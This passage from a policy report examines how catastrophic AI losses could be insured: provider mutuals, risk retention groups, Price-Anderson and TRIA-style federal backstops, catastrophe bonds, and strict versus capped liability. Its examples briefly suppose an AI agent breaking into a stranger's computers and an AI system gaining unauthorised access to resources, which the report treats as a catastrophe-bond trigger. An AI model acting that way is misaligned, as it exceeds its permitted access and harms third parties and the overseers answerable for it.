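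AI providers could copy the clubs' layers fairly easily, but not their membership of thousands of shipowners. Even a terrible collision usually involves only two ships. The clubs also rely on outside reinsurers for most of a very large claim, whereas Trout, Koyejo and colleagues do not expect traditional insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the money for an AI mutual.

The clubs are a poor model for paying victims directly. Many have a "pay to be paid" rule, under which the club reimburses a shipowner only after the owner has paid the victim. If the owner is bankrupt, the victim may get nothing from the club unless a law gives her a direct claim, as it does for some oil spills. The direct claims Afroze proposes would be a considerable improvement.

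### American companies that founded their own insurers

US businesses faced a similar shortage in the mid-1980s. Liability premiums rose several-fold, and insurers withdrew cover from manufacturers, drug companies and many others. In 1985, 34 large companies founded an insurer called ACE with help from the broker Marsh & McLennan. Another 68 companies founded XL the following year. ACE covered the largest claims, and XL covered the layer beneath.

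These were ordinary stock companies, not legal mutuals, but their early customers owned them. Their policy, which became known as the Bermuda form, let a policyholder combine many injuries from the same defect into one occurrence. A drugmaker facing 5,000 suits over one pill could therefore apply a single retention. An AI mutual would need a similar clause. Otherwise, each small claim from a faulty model might fall below the retention, leaving the member to pay them all.

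The founders did not control ACE and XL for long, as both insurers sold shares to the public in the early 1990s and took on ordinary business. ACE bought Chubb in 2016 and adopted its name, and XL became part of AXA in 2018. The two insurers show that large companies will fund their own insurer if they cannot get cover elsewhere. But ACE and XL had dozens of founders in many industries, so a defective drug at one company was not evidence that a chemical plant at another would explode.

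Congress helped smaller businesses with the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, which lets businesses with similar liability risks own an insurer together. This insurer, called a risk retention group, needs a charter from only one state to operate in all of them, and it is mostly exempt from the other states' insurance rules. Congress had allowed such groups for product liability in 1981, and the 1986 law extended them to most commercial liability.

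Large law firms had already formed a mutual, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, in 1979. It now operates as a risk retention group and insures more than 200 firms against malpractice claims. Friedman cites law firms' mutuals because their members compete fiercely and could buy commercial cover instead. In that respect, they are a closer precedent for AI than ACE or XL, although a malpractice claim against one firm rarely leads to claims against the others.

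### Captives, risk retention groups and mutuals

The captive insurer that OpenAI has considered would be a *pure captive*, which has a single owner. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues call their proposed mutual a *group captive*, which has several owners and insures all of them. Of the two, only a group captive shifts any of one AI company's losses to others.

A risk retention group would probably be the quickest way for several providers to start, since the law already exists. It has some limits:

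- It can cover liability, but not damage to a member's own property or its lost revenue during an outage.
- If it fails, state guaranty funds do not protect its policyholders.
- Its owners may not exclude a company solely to gain a competitive advantage over it.

A mutual with an ordinary insurance licence could offer broader cover, but it would have to satisfy regulators in more states.

Trout's preferred law would require the few leading providers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and pure captives would not count. He argues that because a captive is controlled by its parent, it has little reason to object if the parent is overconfident or rushing to beat a competitor. A captive also would not support research that benefits the whole industry. The largest companies could insure themselves cheaply through captives, leaving their smaller rivals without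 a pool to join.

He would accept only insurers with a high financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. This requirement protects victims, but a new mutual could find it difficult to meet. A rating agency would have to decide how much it trusts five AI companies to pay hundreds of millions of dollars on demand.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that this law would not work with outside insurers alone. A few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the providers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they do not. This is a pool that the government would make ordinary insurers join, and it would charge the providers more.

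### The $2 billion update in a five-member pool

Suppose five providers form a mutual and contribute equally to a $500 million fund. One of them releases the faulty update, and the deployers win $2 billion from that provider. The provider pays the first $100 million as its retention, and the fund pays the next $500 million. To cover the remaining $1.4 billion, each of the five members owes $280 million in retrospective premiums, which are further payments due after a large loss.

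| | Firm at fault | Each of the other four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Earlier payments into the fund | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium | $280 million | $280 million | $1.4 billion |
| Total | $480 million | $380 million | $2 billion |

The deployers receive everything they are owed, but the firm at fault pays 24% of the loss and four companies that did nothing wrong pay the other 76%.

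The example favors the mutual because it assumes that the fund is full. If each member paid in $25 million a year, filling it would take four years, and an accident at the end of the first year would leave each member owing $355 million. The example also assumes that every member pays. Even with a full fund, if one member refused or went bankrupt, the other four would owe $350 million each instead of $280 million. Retrospective premiums might come due just as customers and investors were losing confidence in the whole industry, so the mutual would probably want security in advance, such as a bank guarantee.

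A bigger assumption is that the provider legally owes the $2 billion. Under the usual cap of a year's fees, 2,000 deployers that each pay $60,000 a year can recover at most $120 million. The firm at fault would then pay its $100 million retention, the fund would pay $20 million, and nobody would owe a retrospective premium. The deployers would bear the other $1.88 billion. Some contracts are more generous. As Sellers reported, Anthropic's IPO filing discloses uncapped indemnities, but an indemnity for copyright claims, for instance, would not cover mistaken refunds.

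It is also unclear whether the mutual would cover this accident, since no infrastructure collapses and nobody builds a weapon. But Trout's list of risks that insurers could not exclude includes systemic risks from the widespread use of AI agents, and 2,000 customer-service agents making the same mistake might qualify. The members would have to settle this when they wrote the policy.

### Too few members

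A pool of five providers combines very few risks. Suppose that each provider independently has a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss. A provider on its own would have to pay the full amount, while a member of an equal pool would face roughly a 5% chance a year of paying $400 million. The average cost to each provider is about $20 million a year either way, so pooling makes the bills smaller and more frequent without reducing what members pay on average.

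Pooling is worth a lot to a company that a $2 billion bill would destroy and very little to one that could pay it from cash. It is also worth less if the accidents are not independent, for example because the five providers train their models in similar ways and the same defect appears in several.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues agree that there are inherently few customers. They propose that the mutual concentrate on preventing losses, which they consider the cheapest way to reduce the capital it needs. A small membership could help, since five companies can inspect each other more closely than 500 can. But I expect they would have more trouble disciplining each other, because expelling one member would remove a fifth of the pool. Admitting large deployers or cloud companies would bring in more money, but those companies would know less about preventing a model from failing.

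### Careful firms paying for careless ones

A careful provider in the five-member pool would object to paying $380 million for a competitor's mistake and perhaps losing customers to that competitor as well. If it expects this, it will stay out, and the mutual will attract mainly the companies that most need rescuing.

The usual reply is that the mutual can charge riskier members more. In the example, it could make the firm at fault pay a double share of the retrospective premiums. That firm would then owe about $467 million and the others about $233 million each. A larger retention would also leave more of the loss with the company that caused it.

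Both remedies are straightforward to apply after an accident. Before one, the mutual would have to judge which companies are more careful, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. Friedman's suggested formula mostly measures size, so a large provider with excellent safety practices could owe more than a small, reckless one. The mutual's inspections might eventually produce a better measure, but the members would argue over every rating.

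Friedman responds to the more general worry about moral hazard by arguing that the hazard already exists. When a company cannot pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, its victims bear the rest, and they have no way of supervising the company. If other AI companies bore that loss instead, they could at least understand the risk and put pressure on the company responsible. This argument is good when losses exceed what a provider can pay, but it is much less persuasive for the $2 billion update, where a wealthy provider would otherwise have paid for its own mistake.

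### Sharing secrets with competitors

To review an incident properly, the mutual would need to know how a member trained and tested its model. Those details are among the companies' most valuable secrets. An engineer on loan from one member who spends six months reviewing competitors' failures will remember what she learned when she returns to her employer.

The mutual could use permanent staff for the sensitive work and give members only the conclusions. Law firms' mutuals are some evidence that this could work, since they handle confidential details of malpractice claims against firms that face each other in court. Shipowners' clubs also inspect ships, although a ship's condition is less of a trade secret than a training method.

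Plaintiffs' lawyers may be a bigger problem than competitors. If a member writes a frank report about why its model failed, people suing the company will demand a copy. Many states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from disclosure for this reason. No equivalent protection clearly applies to AI companies, so they might send the mutual a cautious document that their lawyers had already edited. The incident reviews would then have much the same defect as the settlements that Trout, Kvist and Dattani criticize.

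### Antitrust limits

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so providers that agree on standards, share information and pay into a common fund would need legal advice.

The insurance itself is probably the part safest from antitrust challenge. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. After the liability insurance crisis of the 1980s, nineteen states accused insurers of conspiring to force changes to ISO's standard general liability form, and in *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993) the Supreme Court allowed boycott claims to go forward.

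Safety agreements carry more antitrust risk because they may have little to do with insurance. If the mutual told its members to delay a new model until it passed certain tests, customers might see five competitors agreeing to hold back a product. A court would probably weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive this review. A standard so expensive that only the five members could meet it would be harder to defend, particularly if customers began requiring suppliers to belong to the mutual.

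Joint research already has some antitrust protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and are liable for ordinary rather than triple damages. Friedman and Afroze would both add an antitrust exemption to the laws they propose. An exemption would give the members more confidence, but it could also protect an agreement that served more to keep out new competitors than to improve safety.

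### Why providers would join without a mandate

The largest providers have the least need for a mutual. *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by people who had planned to found an AI insurer, describes insurance as a way of managing cash flow, which helps a company survive a sudden loss that it could afford over a longer period. The richest providers can pay for the $2 billion update without that help, and they may not want to guarantee the debts of smaller rivals, who would benefit more but have less to contribute.

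A much larger loss, such as a $200 billion accident, would exceed even Anthropic's $131 billion in cash, but a small mutual would not help much. In a mutual of five, each member would owe roughly $40 billion, and it is hard to imagine a board voluntarily agreeing to that. The members would cap their payments well below that amount and leave the victims or the government to bear the rest.

Providers might still join for reasons other than the money. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Trout, Dattani and Kvist also point to business customers in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Small AI vendors already buy insurance to win contracts, and insurers require safeguards before covering a vendor. Membership in a respected mutual could reassure customers in the same way. A provider might also prefer a mutual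 it partly controls to rules Congress would write after an accident.

Trout does not think these reasons are enough and expects a mutual would need a legal mandate. The history of ACE and XL is a little more encouraging, since their founders joined voluntarily. But those founders had lost cover they were used to and still wanted. Leading AI providers have grown very large without much insurance and have not yet had an accident that made them regret it.

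### Steps towards a mutual by late 2026

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. People familiar with the plan told The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

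Trout, Kvist and Dattani published their proposal a week after OpenAI's announcement. They discuss a self-regulatory organisation as one option, but their mutual would also put its members' money at risk. No provider appears to have announced plans to join or fund such a mutual. As planned, the new body would not require its members to pay for each other's accidents, but its standards could become a mutual's conditions for cover and so make one easier to start.

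## The view that government must carry the largest losses

Private insurers and a mutual would leave most of a $200 billion accident unpaid, and some researchers want the federal government to pay part of the rest. These researchers would have private insurers cover ordinary AI mistakes, and most of them would make AI companies pay a great deal before taxpayers paid anything.

Supporters of this view cite the attacks of September 11, 2001 as their main reason for acting before a disaster. Insurers had been covering terrorism in ordinary property policies without charging for it, and they excluded it soon after the attacks. According to a July report by Trout and colleagues, borrowers could then no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded airlines and halted large construction projects. The report warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage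 could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped using the technology. That figure is very rough and relies on models of cyber catastrophes. The disruption after 2001 did happen, though, and insurers now cover AI in much the same way as they covered terrorism before the attacks.

### Who wants a federal backstop, and in what form

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, wants Congress to design a backstop now and commit money later. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses cannot insure. Congress would then decide whether a backstop is needed and, if so, how large it should be. Allen is partly answering the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted.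 If they are right, he says, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, a risk pool run by the industry, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The pool would absorb recurring losses smaller than a catastrophe, whereas the nuclear industry's shared layer is for rare, very large accidents. Covering recurring losses would provide plenty of claims to learn from, but it might also drain the pool before a disaster.

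Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. According to CSIS, he reasons that insurers' scrutiny would force developers to invest in safety. His argument supports compulsory insurance more than public money, but compulsory insurance may require public money if the law demands more cover than insurers will sell. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would sell no more than around $500 million.

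### Trout's fee for each training run

Before joining AIUC, Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure developers directly and charge them according to risk. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. If a new model had a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, for example, a fair fee would be about $100 million.

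Nobody knows that percentage, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, every year. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of them put the risk above 1%, and they had expected only 15% to do so, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to be honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own estimate when setting its fee. The company might then exaggerate its rivals' risks. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

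Some of the money would go back into safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $25 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $5 million.

Trout concedes that a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction. For the worst risks, his fee is a tax that discourages dangerous training, as he says himself. The fee is less suited to accidents that begin after training. The update in the $2 billion example might need so little extra computing power that the provider would owe no new fee.

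### How Price-Anderson pays for a nuclear accident

Most of these proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957, when private insurers would not sell enough liability cover for commercial nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the current layers:

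| Public damage from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers, under the site's policy |
| $500 million to about $15.5 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| About $15.5 billion to $16.3 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge of $7.9 million per reactor |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

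A single insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes the private nuclear policies. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit. The insurers Trout spoke to wanted 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI cover. Decades of experience with reactors explain part of the gap. The nuclear cover is also less generous, because American Nuclear Insurers applies the limit to the site's whole lifetime rather than to each year.

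The next $15 billion would come from retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after a large enough accident. No accident has yet triggered them. Each owner would owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The annual limit protects electricity companies from a sudden large bill, but it could delay compensation to victims.

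The nuclear industry's liability under the Price-Anderson Act ends at about $16.3 billion. Congress must then consider whether to provide more, but the act does not say where the money would come from. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in public damages, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would owe premiums for each of the three damaged reactors.

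For large commercial reactors, the top layer of cover is no longer government money, though AI proposals tend to describe it that way. The original Price-Anderson Act promised $500 million of federal money above the private cover, but Congress later replaced this promise with the retrospective premiums. If an AI law copied today's version, victims of the largest accidents would depend on Congress voting for further compensation.

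Price-Anderson has worked well for smaller accidents. After Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, well within the private layer, but the litigation did not end until 2003. For a severe release of radiation, the act makes reactor owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

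### How the terrorism backstop works

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002 makes the government a reinsurer. Commercial property and liability insurers must offer their customers terrorism cover, and the government promises to share the largest losses. It charges the insurers nothing in advance. The main terms are:

- **Certification.** The Treasury secretary must certify the event as an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of insured losses.
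- **Trigger.** The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million.
- **Deductible.** Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business that the act covers.
- **Federal share.** The government pays 80% of the losses above that deductible, and the insurer pays 20%.
- **Cap.** The programme stops at $100 billion of losses a year, counting the government's and the insurers' payments together.
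- **Recoupment.** If the insurers' own payments fall short of an industry-wide amount, currently around $50 billion, the Treasury must recover its spending up to that amount. It does so through surcharges on commercial policyholders, at $1.40 for every dollar. It may choose to recover the rest.
- **Expiry.** The programme runs until December 31, 2027.

Both dollar thresholds appear in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. The House gave final approval on December 8, 2026, to extending the programme to 2034, and the extension now needs only the president's signature (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The programme had never paid a claim as of June, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026).

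The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) already covers some AI disasters. If terrorists used a model to attack a power grid and the Treasury certified the attack, the government would share the insured losses. TRIA would not cover losses from a faulty update, because that is not terrorism. It also excludes most professional liability insurance, including the errors and omissions policies most likely to cover a chatbot's bad promises. To cover these losses, Congress would have to change both the terrorism requirement and the professional liability exclusion.

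Britain has a similar scheme but charges for the protection. CSIS recounts how Irish republican bombings in London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market, which led Britain to create Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. Insurers pay premiums to Pool Re, which pays the British Treasury for a guarantee and can borrow from it if a disaster exhausts the fund. In 2018 Pool Re began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism, which is a useful precedent for AI, although mistaken refunds would not count as physical damage.

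### A $30 billion AI loss

Suppose a defect in a widely used model causes $30 billion of insured losses in a year. Insurers collect $1 billion a year for AI cover, and Congress has copied TRIA's percentages into a separate AI programme. If every insurer's losses exceed its deductible, the calculation is:

- The insurers' deductible is 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million, which leaves $29.8 billion.
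- The government pays 80% of the remainder, or $23.84 billion.
- The insurers pay the other $5.96 billion, plus the deductible, for a total of $6.16 billion.

Even if the government paid 79% of the loss, the insurers would owe about six times their yearly AI premiums. Some small specialist insurers would probably fail.

TRIA requires insurers to pay much more after a terrorist attack because their deductibles are based on all their premiums in the covered lines, not just the part they charge for terrorism. These deductibles total roughly $50 billion across the industry. If Congress added AI to TRIA and the losses fell evenly across insurers, the insurers would pay the entire $30 billion. Which premiums count could therefore matter more than whether the federal share is 80% or 70%.

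Recoupment has the same problem. In a separate AI programme that followed TRIA's method, the industry-wide amount would be only $200 million. Insurers would have paid more than that, so the Treasury would not have to recover anything. If Congress instead ordered it to recover the full $23.84 billion at TRIA's rate of 140%, the surcharges would total about $33.4 billion, or 33 years of AI premiums. Businesses with no AI policy would have to pay most of the surcharges.

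CSIS prefers Price-Anderson's layers for this reason, although parts of its report call the plan a TRIA-style backstop. It mentions an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $15 billion pool, the two designs would divide the losses as follows:

| | TRIA's percentages, AI premiums only | Price-Anderson-style layers |
|---|---|---|
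| **$2 billion loss** | | |
| Insurers | $0.56 billion | $0.5 billion |
| AI providers' pool | None | $1.5 billion |
| Government | $1.44 billion | $0 |
| **$30 billion loss** | | |
| Insurers | $6.16 billion | $0.5 billion |
| AI providers' pool | None | $15 billion |
| Government | $23.84 billion | $14.5 billion |

The layers are better for taxpayers. With TRIA's percentages, the government would pay 72% of the losses from the $2 billion update, even though a leading provider could cover them all from its own cash. With the layers, taxpayers would pay nothing in that case. But nuclear operators divide their $15 billion among 95 reactors, while five AI providers sharing the same amount would owe $3 billion each. The richest could afford that, though a smaller provider might need the government to guarantee its share, which would bring public money into the middle layer as well.

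### Catastrophe bonds as a private top layer

Some people would rather pass the largest losses to investors. A catastrophe bond pays high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier AI.

The provider would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors might put in $500 million, which that company would keep in safe assets, and the provider would pay them a yearly sum called a coupon. The investors would get their money back if the bond matured without a disaster; otherwise, the company would release the money to pay for the damage. Because the cash would already be set aside, payment would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

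The bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. AI Frontiers considers three:

- A court could award damages against the provider. This ties the payout closely to legal responsibility, but it is slow.
- An instrument or audit could detect a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. Victims could be paid quickly, but the event might occur without much damage, or the damage without the event.
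- AI losses across the whole industry could pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but a careless provider would bear less of the cost of its own failure.

A bond could combine these, for example by moving the money into escrow after a measured failure and releasing it after a court ruling. But catastrophe bonds usually last three or four years, and a major lawsuit can easily take longer, so investors' money might be tied up long after the bond was due to mature.

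The proposal estimates that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking an unfamiliar risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14%, or $50 million to $70 million a year on a $500 million bond, to cover an average annual loss of $10 million. Each provider would also pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices.

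If five developers spent $10 million each, their $50 million a year would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of catastrophe bonds, less than 2% of the $30 billion loss. The proposal suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would cover at most a sixth of the loss. Trout and colleagues also point out that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Catastrophe bonds look more like a supplement to the private layers than a replacement for a public one.

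Investors may also be cautious because an AI catastrophe, unlike a hurricane, would probably send AI shares down just as bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. That may be true, but investors might also refuse to buy because they know much less than the developers and cannot tell whether the price is fair.

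### Whether the backstop is a hidden subsidy

Opponents of Price-Anderson say it subsidises nuclear power, because operators do not have to insure against the full cost of the worst accident. The same objection applies to AI. If the $30 billion loss has a 1% chance each year, a government promise to pay $23.84 billion of it is worth about $238 million a year, almost a quarter of what the insurers collect in premiums. Taxpayers would carry this risk for free even if the backstop never triggered, though Allen is right that it would then require no payments.

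Supporters can answer this by charging for the protection, as Pool Re does and as Trout proposes. Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear programme has made a modest profit for the government. That is weak evidence that the price was right, since an insurer of rare disasters usually makes money until one happens. The federal government also has a poor record of charging enough. Stetler counts flood reinsurance among his precedents, but the national flood insurance programme borrowed so heavily after major hurricanes that Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

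Trout and colleagues suggest that, besides any fee, providers might have to meet security requirements and disclose more about their models in return for the backstop. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems. Insurers cannot get this information any other way, and it would help them price the layers of coverage below the backstop.

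### Companies that expect a bailout

Companies may take more risks if they expect the government to rescue them, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". He thinks it exists whether or not Congress creates a backstop. After a disaster, politicians would find it very hard to refuse help to victims or let an important industry collapse. An explicit programme would at least set the terms beforehand and collect some money from the companies. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes limiting government cover to strictly uninsurable risks and making developers insure the others. Both of his 2024 papers are about risks far larger than the $2 billion update.

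This is a good argument against relying on an unspoken promise, but it does not show that an explicit promise would be smaller. Congress could cap the backstop and still pay the excess if a disaster's losses went over the cap. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that TRIA has made policyholders less careful, which they attribute to the program not charging for its backstop.

TRIA is also a poor moral comparison. The owner of a bombed office tower did not cause the attack, whereas an AI provider would be asking for help with damage from its own product. Anthropic could pay the whole $30 billion from its own cash, and it is difficult to see why taxpayers should pay before it does.

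One remedy would be for the government to pay claims quickly and then recover the money from the provider. TRIA already allows the government to pursue whoever is responsible for a loss it has paid. But the government would ordinarily inherit only the rights of the businesses and insurers it had compensated. If a deployer's contract limited its claim to a year's fees, the government would face the same limit. For the government to recover more, Congress would have to override those contracts, which would require it to decide what providers should owe.

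### Certifying a disaster with no single site

Allen himself considers the nuclear analogy limited. There are about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one federal regulator, and an accident at one is easy to recognize. Every ordinary property and liability policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents, so victims know where to claim. A model defect would affect thousands of deployers insured under many different policies, and no single regulator oversees them all.

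CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. Those definitions would have to settle many questions in a case like the $2 billion update. Some deployers let the chatbot issue refunds without supervision, and others gave it badly written instructions. A few were using an older version of the model and had the same problem for a different reason. Once an insurer had passed its deductible, it would have a strong incentive to attribute every doubtful refund to the update, because the government would then pay 80% of it.

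Providers' records would help investigators separate most of the affected deployers from the rest, because a provider can usually tell which version of a model answered a request and which customer sent it. A fixed list of failures might still omit the failure that happens. An industry-wide loss total, like the one proposed for catastrophe bonds, would avoid some arguments about cause, but someone would still have to decide which losses counted as AI losses.

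Certification has been difficult even for terrorism. The Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. An early version of the House's extension bill gave the Treasury 30 days to announce that it was considering certification and another 90 to decide. Legislators then loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request, according to the American Public Power Association. A Treasury secretary might be even slower to declare that one of the country's most valuable companies had caused a national disaster.

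CSIS warns that without clear wording, lawsuits over the trigger could take up the programme's first decade. It cites Merck's claim for its NotPetya losses. Merck and its insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. That dispute involved one policyholder and an exclusion that insurers had used for generations. Until courts had tested the new wording, an insurer could not safely count on federal money when deciding how much AI cover to sell.

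## Opposing views on the liability rule: widen it or limit it

Liability insurance and mutual pools pay what AI companies legally owe, so their value depends on how much the law makes those companies owe. A company that doesn't expect to lose lawsuits has little reason to buy coverage or join a pool. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to an expert group that had recommended insurance to California but written little about liability. They add that compulsory insurance would not fix the problem, because insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out, and premiums therefore won't reflect harms for which the courts hold nobody responsible.

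Suppose the $2 billion update has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If the deployers' contracts limit their total recovery to $120 million, the provider's insurer expects to pay only $1.2 million a year. The insurer might still give a discount for careful testing, but the discount would be about a seventeenth of what it should be.

### The case for wider liability

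Negligence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Suppose a provider runs all the usual tests, and its AI agent then breaks into a stranger's computers and causes $100 million of damage. If no known precaution would have prevented this, the provider probably owes nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability it would owe the full $100 million, which gives it a reason to look for new precautions or delay the release.

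Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known supporter of this approach. He wants courts to treat some advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. He does not want strict liability everywhere. He and his colleagues would ease the rules for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, as self-driving cars might.

Weil and Arnold think liability suits AI because people disagree so much about the danger. A safety regulation imposes costs on everyone immediately, so legislators have to agree beforehand that the risk is real and know which precautions work. Companies pay damages only if the harm occurs. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are science fiction should therefore expect strict liability for them to cost very little. However, companies would still have to pay for insurance and lawyers before any harm occurred.

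They also compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for damage they would otherwise ignore. A tax on AI risk would be a closer equivalent, but they consider it impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Trout's survey-based fee for each training run is a tax of this kind.

Under wider liability of this kind, the deployers in the $2 billion example would still bear $1.88 billion of the loss, because the caps in their contracts would remain in force. Weil and Arnold would let companies divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate.

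### Punitive damages for a near miss

Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk, Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a disaster, courts should compensate the victims for their losses and add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage that nobody could pay. The expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose also a 5% chance that the same weakness will first cause a $40 million accident. To make the provider face the full $1 billion in advance, the court would divide $1 billion by 5% and add the resulting $20 billion to the damages for the $40 million accident.

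The award depends heavily on the court's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the court put that chance at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $2 billion; at 1 in 1,000, they would be $200 billion. Weil and Arnold say nobody can measure this sort of probability beforehand. A court would have an accident to study, but one accident may not narrow the range much. A provider could also reduce its expected bill by preventing small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

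Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. States generally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times $40 million is $360 million, less than 2% of what Weil's method requires here. Congress could change the conduct requirement but could not simply override the constitutional limit. Weil and colleagues expect insurers to cover some liability for near misses, but California and New York do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

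### The case for limits

Supporters of limits want companies to know roughly what an accident could cost them. A provider sells one model for thousands of uses and cannot foresee every mistake a deployer will make. Juries in different states may also reach different verdicts about the same model. A cap on damages would let the provider decide how much insurance to buy and how much cash to keep. The cap would help insurers less, since their policies already limit what they pay.

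The White House made a version of this argument in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026. In a passage on protecting children, it asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who dislikes most of the framework, agreed with that request in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*.

Critics also question whether courts are competent to judge these cases. To decide whether a model was defective, a jury may have to compare the training method the provider used with one it rejected, after hearing experts who disagree about both. By then, the provider may have replaced the model several times. Weil and Arnold reply that a court at least knows what went wrong, while a regulator has to guess. That is true, but it does not help a developer who wants to know before release what a court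 will later consider reasonable.

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet a published standard. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed in 2025 that the government license private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certified developers would be safe from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, and the government could revoke the licence of any body that was too lax.

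Weil and Arnold consider safe harbours risky while nobody knows which precautions work, because a developer that had met the requirements would have little reason to do more. They also note that a company can already use its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care. A safe harbour therefore adds protection only in cases where the jury would have found that compliance was not enough.

The two sides are closer on routine accidents than their general positions suggest. Weil and Arnold accept that there may be a case for limiting liability in fields such as healthcare, where patients often come to harm even when everyone has been careful. They worry much more about limiting it for rare disasters, where a lawsuit is less likely to be unfounded.

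### Trout's strict, capped and exclusive liability

Trout combines parts of both views. For a narrow set of catastrophes, he would make the developer's liability:

- **Strict**, so that victims need not prove carelessness.
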